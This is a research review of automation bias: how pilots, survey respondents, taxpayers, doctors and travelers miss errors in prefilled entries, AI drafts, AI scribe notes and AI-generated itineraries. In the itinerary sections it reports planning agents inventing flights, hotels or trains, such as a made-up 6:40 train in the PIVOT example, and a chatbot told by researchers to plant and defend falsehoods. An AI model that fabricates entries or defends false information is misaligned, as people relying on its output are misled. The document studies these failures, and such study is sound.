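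The 59% applies only to events the aid missed. Suppose office software flags 95 of 100 problems, and an assistant acts on all the flags and notices 59% of the rest. About two problems get through, compared with three for an unaided assistant who catches 97%. The aid can make people much less watchful and still leave slightly fewer problems, provided it flags enough of them and doesn't add wrong advice.

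Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of highly computerized aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" seeing indications they would have expected but that were not there. An employer who asks an assistant whether they checked an invoice may likewise get a sincere but wrong answer.

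### Pilots who approved the wrong instruction

The experiment closest to an approval button studied what aviation researchers call management by consent, in which automation proposes an action and carries it out only if a person agrees. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. During each descent, the pilots received clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control, such as to follow a route or change altitude. Every descent contained a different problem that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

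*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, sorts the problems into two groups. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is unsuitable or impossible, as when a pilot is told to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an undesirable way. In an office, a bill for the wrong amount would be a goal conflict, and software entering a correct bill in the wrong month would be an implementation conflict.

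The pilots often failed to notice, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001) gives an example in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. When a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits already entered for the approach, on the assumption that they no longer apply. Pilots often miss the deletion because they look at the indications they expect to change, and they have no reason to expect this one. Similarly, an assistant approving a changed flight would check the new departure time but might not think to check whether the hotel booking was still there.

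In some flights the clearance loaded into the aircraft's computers automatically, which allows a comparison close to that between approving an entry and typing it. Olson describes the result of a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment. Pilots with automatic loading knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice the impossible descent. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slower to take the right action, and some tried to fix an autopilot that was working properly.

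That favors manual entry, but the findings on pilots' trust fit the usual complacency explanation less well. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation on the research, reports that poor detection was associated with both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation. If complacency toward the automation were the main problem, pilots who distrusted it should have done better. Perhaps they were busy supervising the computer and had less attention for the controller's instructions. The finding about air traffic control is easier to apply to an office, where an assistant may accept a strange bill because the supplier has always been honest.

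### Pilots who did better without typing

An older experiment suggests the opposite. *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992) followed up a study of six pilots in which automation seemed to make bad clearances harder to catch. The earlier study had changed both the level of automation and the way clearances appeared, so nobody could tell which was responsible.

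Hahn and Hansman tested nine airline pilots who averaged more than 13,000 flying hours. Clearances arrived by voice, as text or as a drawing on the flight displays. In some flights the pilot typed the clearance into the flight computer, and in others it loaded automatically once the pilot accepted it. Each flight included one clearance that led into a storm and one with a faulty route, such as an approach to a runway that did not exist at the destination.

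Pilots caught 96% of the clearances into storms, so typing could have helped only slightly. They caught only 55% of the faulty routes. That rate was 64% when the route loaded automatically and 42% when they typed it. Typing took longer, and several pilots said that automatic loading would give them more time to evaluate the clearance.

The evidence is thin. Hahn and Hansman based the comparison on 52 faulty routes, after excluding 28 that turned out to be ambiguous, and could not confirm the difference statistically. By a rough calculation, about four more catches in the typing flights would have eliminated the difference. The simulator's keyboard layout also differed from a real cockpit's, which put typing at a disadvantage. Half of the typing procedures used voice clearances, compared with a third of the automatic ones, and pilots caught fewer errors overall when clearances came by voice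 than when they came as drawings.

The two experiments can both be right because the planted errors were different. A pilot has to know the aircraft's current altitude to notice that a "descent" leads upward, and typing altitudes may help the pilot remember it. Noticing that a route leads to the wrong airport requires thinking about the whole flight, and typing waypoint names may interfere with that. This is consistent with Olson's own review of the research, according to which automation can reduce pilots' grasp of details while freeing attention for the larger plan. An assistant who types entries may therefore be better able to question an amount, while one who approves automated entries may be better able to question whether the trip makes sense, if they use the time saved to do so.

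How the information was presented had a clearer effect than who entered it. When the cockpit display showed the new route on the same map as the weather, pilots immediately spotted every clearance into a storm. With voice or text, they spotted only about half at first but caught most of the rest later.

### Experience, training and accountability

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both beginners and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Experts may still be better at rejecting wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and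 46%.

Similar errors occur with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with the help of a model's recommendations. Half the doctors saw recommendations with errors planted in three of the cases. They scored about 73%, while doctors who saw only sound recommendations scored about 85%. If the whole drop came from the three flawed cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, so such training does not remove the problem.

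The evidence is mixed on whether holding people accountable makes them more careful with automation. In Mosier and colleagues' experiment, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but this came from a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors than other students. Professionals may already feel about as accountable as an experimenter can make them, which would explain why the pilots' results were different.

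### Why people who are trying still miss rare errors

Complacency means not looking, but people also miss rare things while looking straight at them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for tools among overlapping objects, a task somewhat like screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

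People miss rare targets partly because they give up on each image sooner and partly because they need stronger evidence before they say a target is there. In a follow-up, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect mainly to the second reason. People could still tell targets from clutter about as well as when targets were common, but they were more reluctant to answer yes.

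That reluctance makes some sense. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of wrong ledger entries look odd and so do 5% of correct ones. If one entry in ten is wrong, an odd-looking entry has a 64% chance of being an error. If one in a thousand is wrong, the chance is under 2%. An assistant who has looked into fifty odd-looking entries and found nothing will reasonably be less curious about the next, and may miss a real error.

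Software that makes fewer errors can therefore lower the share of errors the assistant catches, even if the assistant keeps reading every entry. The number of missed errors can still fall. At the rates in the 2005 experiment, people would miss 35 tools in a set of 1,000 images containing 500 tools in total, and three in a set of 1,000 images containing ten.

The effect may be weaker or stronger in an office. Unlike the searchers, who knew what a tool looked like, an assistant has to recognize many kinds of mistake, some of them new. Rewards can also have the opposite effect and lead people to raise false alarms, as the prize did in Klein's pension experiments.

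### When looking less often is sensible

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to much of this research. People have limited attention and many things to watch, so they should look less often at something that seldom goes wrong. Anyone who does this will miss some failures that happen between looks. To prove complacency, researchers would therefore have to work out how often a person should look and show that the person looked less often.

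An invented office shows how far this can go. An assistant receives 400 entries a month from software, and errors are equally likely on all of them. Checking one entry takes a dollar's worth of time and catches an error 80% of the time. A check pays for itself if

chance of an error × 0.8 × cost of the error > $1

An error would cost more than $25 on 300 of the entries, more than $125 on 100 of them, and more than $1,250 on ten.

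| Entries the software gets wrong | A check pays if an error would cost more than | Entries worth checking | Errors in the month | Detection rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 | 300 | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| 1% | $125 | 100 | 4 | 20% | 3.2 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | 10 | 0.4 | 2% | 0.4 |

As the software improves, this assistant's detection rate falls from 60% to 2%, even though they make the right decision about every entry. The errors left in the ledger also fall, from eight a month to less than one. Someone who looked only at the detection rate would wrongly conclude that the assistant had stopped caring.

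People who do look may still miss errors for reasons unrelated to trust. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. Alberdi (2009) argues that words like "over-reliance" can hide such causes and lead organizations to the wrong remedy. More training, for instance, won't help much if the problem is the screen layout.

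The objection has limits, because an assistant can check at a sensible rate only if they know how often the software fails, and they learn this mostly by checking. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, 300 checks without an error rule out an error rate above about 1%, while 20 rule out only rates above about 14%. Software can also get worse after an update or when a supplier changes its invoices, so even very reliable software still needs some checks.

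The assistant and the employer may also disagree about how much checking is sensible, because the assistant does the checking but the employer bears most of the consequences of errors. Checking ten entries a month could be a reasonable use of the assistant's attention and still be too little for the employer.

Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment only partly answers the objection. Some of the participants with constant reliability had a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so they surely needed to check it often. But they also had to steer an aircraft and manage fuel, and how they should have divided their attention depends on how much each task was worth. Participants whose automation changed in reliability every ten minutes also had good reason to check more often, because they could predict less from its past performance.

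Counting checks as well as missed errors would give better evidence of complacency. In the invented office, suppose the software gets 1% of entries wrong and 100 entries are worth checking. If, according to the records, the assistant opened the invoices for only 30 of them, they are checking too little, even in a month when nothing went wrong. If they opened all 100 and an error got through on one of the other 300, they are not complacent. It would also be a sign of complacency if the assistant kept checking 100 entries after the error rate rose to 5%, with evidence of the rise on the screen.

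Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, came close to this kind of test. They had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, and recorded which ones the students looked at before accepting it. Students often accepted a diagnosis without checking every necessary reading. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more readings than those who had only been told it could fail, but still not all of them. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, a few students followed it.

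Moray and Inagaki could still reply that full confirmation is too strict a standard for an aid that is usually right, but that would not easily explain the effect of training. The aid was equally reliable for both groups and both knew it could be wrong, so the difference in how much they checked came from whether they had seen it make a mistake during training.

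## What people do with wrong entries in prefilled forms and AI drafts

A wrong value already filled in on a form is the office equivalent of a wrong diagnosis from a life-support aid. The person who opens the form can change the value or let it through. Researchers have studied this choice in surveys, tax returns, data labeling and medicine.

Most of these studies show how many wrong entries people accept. To compare approving an entry with typing it, a study also needs a group that produces the entry without help, because people working unaided make mistakes and overlook things too. The tax experiments had such a group, but the survey, the data-labeling experiment and the study of doctors' messages did not.

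### A false reminder about welfare benefits

Panel surveys question the same people again every year or so. Interviewers often read out a person's previous answer before asking what has changed, partly to help the person remember and partly to save time. Survey researchers call the old answer a preload, because the computer loads it into the questionnaire in advance, and it works much like a prefilled entry.

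Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, studied a German welfare panel survey in which some of the answers preloaded from earlier interviews were wrong. At the previous interview, 393 heads of household had reported that they used to receive a certain unemployment benefit but no longer did. Because of a processing mistake, interviewers told them that they had reported still receiving it, and asked how long it had continued. Only 30.1% objected. The rest answered as though the statement were true, usually by saying that the benefit had ended some time after the previous interview.

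Eggs and Jäckle matched 354 of the households to official benefit records. In 74 cases the preload happened to be correct, because the household had been receiving the benefit and had wrongly said otherwise. Of these households, 92% accepted the preload, compared with 64.3% of the 280 households for which it was false. The respondents were therefore not agreeing to everything, but they detected only about 36% of the false preloads, with a false alarm rate of about 8%.

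Eggs and Jäckle found that signs of laziness did not predict who would accept the false preload. They looked at whether interviewers had noted that the person seemed interested, and whether the person rounded most amounts of money in the survey, gave the same answer to a whole set of questions, or often said "don't know".

A person's benefit history predicted whether they accepted the false preload. Among people who had received the benefit in two or more separate periods around the time of the previous interview, 84% accepted it, compared with 60% of the others. Acceptance was 80% when the benefit had ended one to three months before that interview, and 48% when it had ended at least 14 months before.

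The measures of effort were crude, and a sample of 280 could miss a modest effect of motivation. Still, we would expect this pattern if the question was hard. Someone whose benefit has stopped and started several times will struggle to say whether they were receiving it in a particular month. And if the benefit had ended only a month earlier, the false statement was nearly true. In an office, people may likewise miss wrong entries most often in the messiest supplier accounts, where bills come irregularly and some are part payments or corrections.

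The wording of the question probably mattered too. Interviewers asked when the benefit had ended without asking whether the preloaded entry was right, so people had to challenge the question to correct the entry. An approval screen has the same weakness if it asks which month a bill belongs to without asking whether the company owes the money. Everyone in the German survey got the same wording, so Eggs and Jäckle could not test its effect.

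Aughinbaugh and Gardecki reported an earlier mistake in an American panel survey in 2008. Interviewers reminded 610 people of an answer they had given about welfare two interviews earlier, although they had since given the opposite answer. Only a third corrected it. Nobody had checked the answers against official records, so some of the people who accepted the old answer may have been right.

Most people who accepted a false statement about the past still reported the present correctly. Where the German preload was wrong, 12% of the people who accepted it then misreported whether they were currently receiving the benefit, compared with 1% of those who corrected it. Part of that gap may exist because people with complicated histories are more likely to make both mistakes.

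### Income that is missing or counted twice

Respondents had no obvious reason to keep quiet about a false preload, but a mistake in a tax return can save the taxpayer money. In *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* (2017), Fonseca and Grimshaw had 554 working people in the UK fill in an online return for an invented taxpayer. A profile listed the taxpayer's income and expenses, including two payments for self-employed work. Participants kept the invented income, converted into real money, minus the tax they declared and any fines. Cheating could earn them up to £13.56, and the chance of an audit was at most 10%.

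One group started with a blank form. The other groups' forms already contained a figure for self-employment income. This figure was correct, too low because one payment was missing, or too high because one payment appeared twice. Three of the groups with a missing payment also had a feature meant to make them more careful. The share of correct returns in the table comes from Fonseca and Grimshaw's statistical model and leaves out one expense that nobody could verify.

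| Income field | Correct returns | Average amount declared, compared with the blank form |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 68% | |
| Correct figure | 73% | 6% more |
| One payment counted twice | 39% | 15% more |
| One payment missing | 46% | 16% less |
| Payment missing, field locked | 30% | 24% less |
| Payment missing, permanent warning | 46% | 11% less |
| Payment missing, warning only after a low entry | 57% | 5% less |

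Correct prefilling helped most in the prefilled field, where 99% of people had the right figure, compared with 75% of those given a blank form. Some of the 25% who got the blank form wrong were presumably cheating, so the difference doesn't measure typing mistakes alone. People could still cheat in other fields, and the gain over the whole return, from 68% to 73%, could be due to chance. Prefilling did not make people faster on average.

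When the prefilled form counted a payment twice, 40% of people declared too much, compared with about 5% of those who started with a blank form. Of the 35 people who overdeclared, 28 had left the prefilled figure unchanged. By a rough calculation, this cost each of them about £5, when average earnings were about £30. They had nothing to gain from the error, so they probably missed it or trusted the form more than their own papers.

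This is direct evidence for manual entry, because people accepted a mistake they would rarely have made themselves. But the profile listed each payment only once, so the duplicate was an entry error, unlike a bill a supplier sends twice.

At face value, the table suggests that prefilling leaves more correct returns than a blank form only if the software counts a payment twice in fewer than about 15% of cases. At exactly 15%, the share of correct returns would be 0.85 × 73% + 0.15 × 39%, or about 68%, the same as with a blank form. This threshold is very uncertain because it depends on the five-point gain, which could be due to chance.

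### Errors people miss and errors they welcome

When a payment was missing, leaving the prefilled figure alone saved money, so people who left it hadn't necessarily overlooked the error. In Fonseca and Grimshaw's group with no extra prompt, 43 people declared too little. Fifteen of them kept the prefilled figure but were honest everywhere else, so they may have overlooked the missing payment, though some may have noticed it and said nothing. The other 28 changed the figure to another wrong one or also cheated elsewhere, so they had evidently decided to underdeclare.

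An assistant who processes suppliers' bills usually gains nothing from a wrong amount, so the case of the people whose income was counted twice is a better guide to that work. The case of the missing payment is more relevant to an employee approving a prefilled claim for their own travel expenses, if the software has overstated the mileage.

Van Dijk, Goslinga and colleagues (2020), in *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*, also compared prefilled returns with blank ones. In Van Dijk's summary of the results, compliance was highest when the prefilled figures were correct, lower when nothing was prefilled, lower still when the figures overstated what people owed, and lowest when they understated it. Doxey, Lawson and Stinson (2021), in *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance*, likewise found that in some circumstances people complied less with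 a prefilled return than with one they completed themselves. They linked this to the idea that people find it easier to leave a falsehood in place than to state one.

Prefilling can also affect what people enter in the fields left blank. Fonseca and Grimshaw cite Kotakorpi and Laamanen (2015), who studied Finnish tax records from the years when the authorities were introducing prefilled returns. People with a prefilled return were more likely to report the items already on it and less likely to claim deductions that were not prefilled. If the same happens in an office, an office assistant may approve the date and amount that the software filled in and never look for the discount it left out.

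In van Dijk and colleagues' experiment, some participants had to confirm that each item on a prefilled tax return was accurate. This improved compliance only when the return overstated what they owed. Confirming each item probably made people look again and notice errors they had missed, but only those about to overpay would save money by correcting them.

In Fonseca and Grimshaw's experiment, one group had to tick a box before they could edit the prefilled figure. This lock cut the share of correct returns from 46% to 30%. It made correcting the figure more work than leaving it alone, and honest participants took almost a minute longer with the lock than without it. Accounting software that makes users reopen an entry or give a reason for every change could have the same effect.

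Another group saw a permanent message that most people in their position declared more than 40,000 units of the experiment's currency, and that lower figures were more likely to lead to an audit. This message had no clear effect. When it appeared only after someone entered less than 40,000, people declared significantly more, and the total was no longer clearly below that of the blank-form group. The share of correct returns rose from 46% to 57%, but this could be due to chance. The message seems mainly to have made people underdeclare by smaller amounts.

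The message mentioned audits, so it may have worked by frightening people as much as by drawing their attention to the figure. Its designers also knew the correct income, 52,300, and could set the threshold between that and the false figure. A tax authority could not do this, because it would have prefilled the correct income if it had known it. An office can use past bills as a rough substitute, since they can show that an amount is unusual, though not what it should be.

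### Checking an AI's reading of a table

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, removed the motive to leave errors alone and made the work more like checking invoices. They had 2,784 people look at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a value for a particular year and type of emission, supposedly read by an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The task is a form of dependent verification, with an AI in place of the first clerk. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves to control the errors.

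The performance measure covered seven of the tables, four of which came with a wrong value. Participants judged about two-thirds of the seven correctly. Accepting every value would have given a score of 43%, and rejecting every value 57%.

Detection depended heavily on the type of error:

- When the value contained a mistake such as a wrong digit, people caught it 82% of the time.
- When the value came from the wrong year or the wrong type of emission, they caught it about 77% of the time.
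- When the value was in the right place but broke the rules for what counted, they caught it 31% of the time.

People were therefore fairly good at comparing a value with the table but poor at judging whether it was the right value to use. Choosing between the total and the balance due on an invoice requires the same kind of judgment. The junior accountants who accepted AI output even when the software's confidence was low may have struggled with this judgment.

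Half of the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to supply a value accepted more of the wrong values, as we would expect if people avoid extra work. But they also rejected fewer of the right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. That difference in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to reject the AI's values, whether they were right or wrong.

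Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody creates work for themselves by finding an error. An assistant working alone could flag doubtful entries first and fix them later, but would still have to do both jobs.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no consistent effect. It was only £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, and people may already have been doing their best. Whether the AI's first three values were all right or all wrong also made no difference. By contrast, the students in Bahner and colleagues' study checked more after seeing their diagnostic aid fail in training. The results may differ because an early error can teach people to be careful only if they notice it.

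Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation. The more skeptical half caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct values. Attitudes can't be randomly assigned, so skeptics may just be more careful people.

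The skeptics' advantage also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a skeptic catches 10 percentage points more of the wrong values than an enthusiast does, but also mistakenly rejects 10 points more of the right ones. If four values in seven are wrong, the skeptic's accuracy would be about 1.4 points higher than the enthusiast's. If the software gets only 1% of entries wrong, it would be 9.8 points lower. Even if most of the mistaken rejections only waste time, the experiment doesn't show that an office with good software should choose its most suspicious employee as the reviewer.

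Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's values. Beck and colleagues say that a group that did not see them would have been valuable, but that they could not include one. People reading the tables unaided might have missed the same rules and chosen the same wrong figures.

### Doctors who send the draft

More expertise might be expected to help with errors that require judgment. Doctors receive many messages from patients through online portals, and AI can now draft the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 such messages with drafts to review, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them:

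- One draft misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

When 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages, between 13 and 15 of them failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors in the drafts, according to the medical reference service epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that only one physician fixed all four errors and that 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on automated checking of medical notes, reports that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors,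 between a quarter and a third of the time.

Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four others edited the draft and still left the problem in. An employer who treated edits as proof of careful review would have missed those four failures.

Biro and colleagues suggested complacency as a possible cause, since most of the drafts were sound. But 14 sound drafts are not many to build trust on, and the physicians may have already viewed the technology favorably or misjudged the hard cases. No group answered the messages without drafts, so it is unclear which errors the physicians would have made anyway. A doctor writing from scratch would not have copied a misspelled drug name, but might still have thought the child had a stomach bug.

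Doctors in real clinics also have more choice about using a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how often faulty replies reach patients, though an edited reply can still be wrong.

### Errors in AI-written medical notes

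AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the medical note, also give the doctor a draft to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, most of them recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients or other existing test cases. They used two AI models from different companies to try to refute each suspected error, and a third to settle disagreements. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that was not refuted.

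The scribes had no access to a patient record, which would often have supplied names and dates. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%. The figure also depends heavily on the standard of review. In a sample of 115 notes, the strict procedure found errors in 28%, while a single model with more lenient instructions found them in 97%. An employer comparing two products' error rates would need to know that both were measured by the same standard.

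Many of the errors would look normal to a reader who had not been present. Notes of telephone calls from two of the scribes included physical examinations, and some notes listed tests as done when the doctor had only planned them. A doctor who has just spoken to the patient has a good chance of noticing such errors, as a controller does with a spoken instruction. Fox and colleagues did not measure how often doctors notice them.

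Doctors' own reports can't fill that gap, because people report only the errors they notice. In a survey of British general practitioners, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of those who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes. Some 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for two months and assessed 356 of the notes. Fox and colleagues report that these physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of the notes they assessed, close to the 15.4% that Fox's team found in its own audit.

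Human checking can sometimes remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is far better than the physicians did with the drafted messages. One likely reason is that speech recognition often turns a familiar phrase into an obviously wrong one, whereas a drafted message can be fluent and still give bad advice. The review also notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to think of something that is not there.

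Fox and colleagues had no doctor-written notes to compare with the scribes' notes, but they cite a vendor-written evaluation (Palm and colleagues, 2025) that found unsupported statements in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' own notes for the same consultations. Both figures are rough because the evaluation used a single yes-or-no rating. If they are right and doctors fixed a third of the faulty AI notes, about 21% of AI-written notes would remain faulty, close to the rate for notes doctors wrote themselves. If doctors fixed 88% of the faulty notes, about 4% of AI-written notes would remain faulty.

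## How users check AI-generated schedules and itineraries

No published trial seems to have compared people who build their own schedule or itinerary with people who accept one made by AI, though researchers can compare AI-written medical notes with those doctors write themselves. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people handle wrong answers from AI and found that few studies measured whether people doubted or checked an answer before acting on it. The evidence on itineraries is therefore indirect. Tests of planning software show what faults users need to catch, and a few studies show what people do with a faulty plan.

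Checking an itinerary also differs from checking an invoice. Software that fills in a ledger line copies from a document, so the assistant can compare the line with the document. Planning software copies some entries, such as the flights in a booking confirmation, but it chooses others, such as a museum visit on Tuesday morning, and the assistant has no document to compare those with. If the museum is closed on Tuesdays, the calendar will contain a source error even if the assistant copies the suggestion correctly.

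### What planning software gets wrong

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, tested 15 AI agents on 800 trip requests, 533 of which had a workable solution. The agents searched an invented database of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. A plan counted as perfect only if it met every requirement. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6, produced a perfect plan for 46.2% of the solvable requests, while the median agent did so for 6.6%. In an earlier test that Qi and colleagues cite, TravelPlanner, an agent using GPT-4-Turbo passed only 0.6% of the tasks.

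GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97% of the impossible requests and gave the right reason. Its failures elsewhere were uneven:

- It failed to meet needs implied by the kind of traveler in 53.7% of the tasks that had such needs.
- It left too little time to get from one event to the next on the same day in 13.3% of the tasks where this applied.
- It invented at least one flight, hotel, attraction or car in about 5% of tasks.

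An implied need is one that the request does not spell out. For example, a request might mention a disabled traveler or a family with pets, and the agent had to work out what facilities to look for. The scoring was strict, since a plan failed if it missed one facility in one city. If GPT-5.6 had never invented anything or planned an impossible day, its score would have risen only to roughly 51%, so a reviewer who checked only names and times would not have fixed most of the faulty plans.

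*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on conversations in which travelers changed their requirements or ran into problems such as bad weather. The study checked the plans against fixed rules and had other AI models play the traveler and score each activity for such things as fatigue and time pressure. The tested models tended to produce plans that were possible but exhausting and strayed far from the preferences in the traveler's profile. They also often lost track of earlier requirements as the conversation went on. An administrative assistant who tells the software about a traveler's needs on Monday and changes the hotel on Tuesday should therefore check that the new plan still meets those needs.

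Plans for simpler trips seem better. In Huang, Du and Zhang's *AlterAtlas* (2026), two people who knew the area well rated 51 AI-generated plans for a day out on foot, giving them an average of 8.1 out of 10 for feasibility and 7.8 for how well they suited the traveler. The raters still found stops in an odd order and inefficient routes.

One fault can also cause others. *PIVOT* (2026) describes a plan for a two-day trip from Hangzhou to Shaoxing. The traveler wanted a train between 6:00 and 7:00 in the morning, but the agent's search returned only one at 16:30, so the agent made up a 6:40 train. The resulting schedule put a visit to a scenic area at 17:35, after it had closed at 17:00. A reviewer who fixed this by moving the visit to the next morning would still have left the nonexistent train in the plan.

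In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, an airline's chatbot misled a customer. The tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A traveler with an AI itinerary is in a similar position, although the chatbot was answering a question rather than planning a trip. The correct opening hours may be easy to find online, but nothing in the itinerary gives the traveler a reason to check them.

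### What people keep from a faulty plan

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people three kinds of task, one of which was to plan a trip to Copenhagen in 15 minutes with the help of a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include 20 pieces of false information, such as wrong admission prices and attractions that were not in the city, and to defend it if anyone asked about it. Participants could also search the web. The researchers counted how many of the falsehoods ended up in each itinerary.

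People who kept many falsehoods typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit the text. People who kept few pasted one to three times a minute, and sometimes typed changes or deleted parts afterwards. Some of this second group also read through the task first, and one of them described trying to "imagine if I truly travel to Copenhagen".

Liu and colleagues did not assign people to type or paste, so the result doesn't establish that typing helps people catch errors. Careful people may both edit more and check more. The measure also favored short itineraries, because people who paste whole paragraphs include more claims, and so more false ones, even if they read just as carefully. Everyone used the chatbot to plan the trip, so the study can't show how many mistakes people would have made without it.

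People who build their own plans seem to do much of their checking while they plan. Huang and colleagues interviewed seven frequent trip planners, who all started with fixed points such as a hotel or a reservation and imagined how the day would go as they fitted other stops around them. One considered whether children would have restrooms when they needed them, and another whether a hill would be too tiring. Four of the seven came to trust a plan by researching the places and checking that the route was feasible.

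Imagining the day did not always reveal the problems, though. Huang and colleagues then had 11 people plan two one-day walking trips, each for at least two travelers or for one traveler in different circumstances. They planned one trip by their usual methods, which for seven of them included the Gemini chatbot, and the other with AlterAtlas, the researchers' own software, which simulates how each traveler would feel during the day. Participants often accepted their first complete plan when they used their usual methods. While using AlterAtlas, one realized that a small restaurant was risky for a friend with allergies, and another that a route would be too much for an older father.

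The study was small, had no planted faults and apparently always introduced the new software second. Participants said they understood their plans better with it, but that is weak evidence that they caught more faults. Blanchard and colleagues mention an experiment in which people found AI search more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Still, the allergy example is a useful warning for people who advocate building a plan oneself, because the participant knew the friend well and had often eaten out with them, but thought of the danger only when the software raised it.

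### Editing the plan and supervising the steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an AI assistant's work by taking part in it. In the study, 248 people used an assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, including setting an alarm, booking flights and planning a week in Japan. The assistant first wrote a plan, a numbered list of steps, and then carried out the steps one at a time.

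Some participants could edit the plan, some could supervise the steps, some could do both and some could do neither. Supervisors saw each action before the assistant took it, and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different one. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Its error rates are therefore a poor guide to those of today's software, but how people responded to its errors is still informative.

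Editing did more harm than good to the plans. Three of the six started with the top quality score of five, and editing lowered their averages to between 4.3 and 4.8. Only one plan improved significantly, with its average rising from 2.0 to about 2.4. In that plan, the assistant had combined two currency exchanges into a single step. The editing format's strict rules may explain some of the damage, but anyone who revises a sound plan can add errors to it, and more plans will start out sound as the software improves.

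Supervision clearly helped with only one task, the trip to Japan. The request listed seven sights and activities, fixed the visit to Nara's deer park for October 4, and limited hotels to 10,000 yen a night. The assistant's plan was sound, but when carrying it out, the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Supervision raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%, so supervisors corrected roughly a fifth of the trips that would otherwise have failed.

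The supervisors may have done better than the editors because they saw the itinerary the assistant had actually picked, while the editors saw a plan of what it was going to do. The supervisors could have found the mismatch by comparing the itinerary with the request, yet most of the trips still went wrong.

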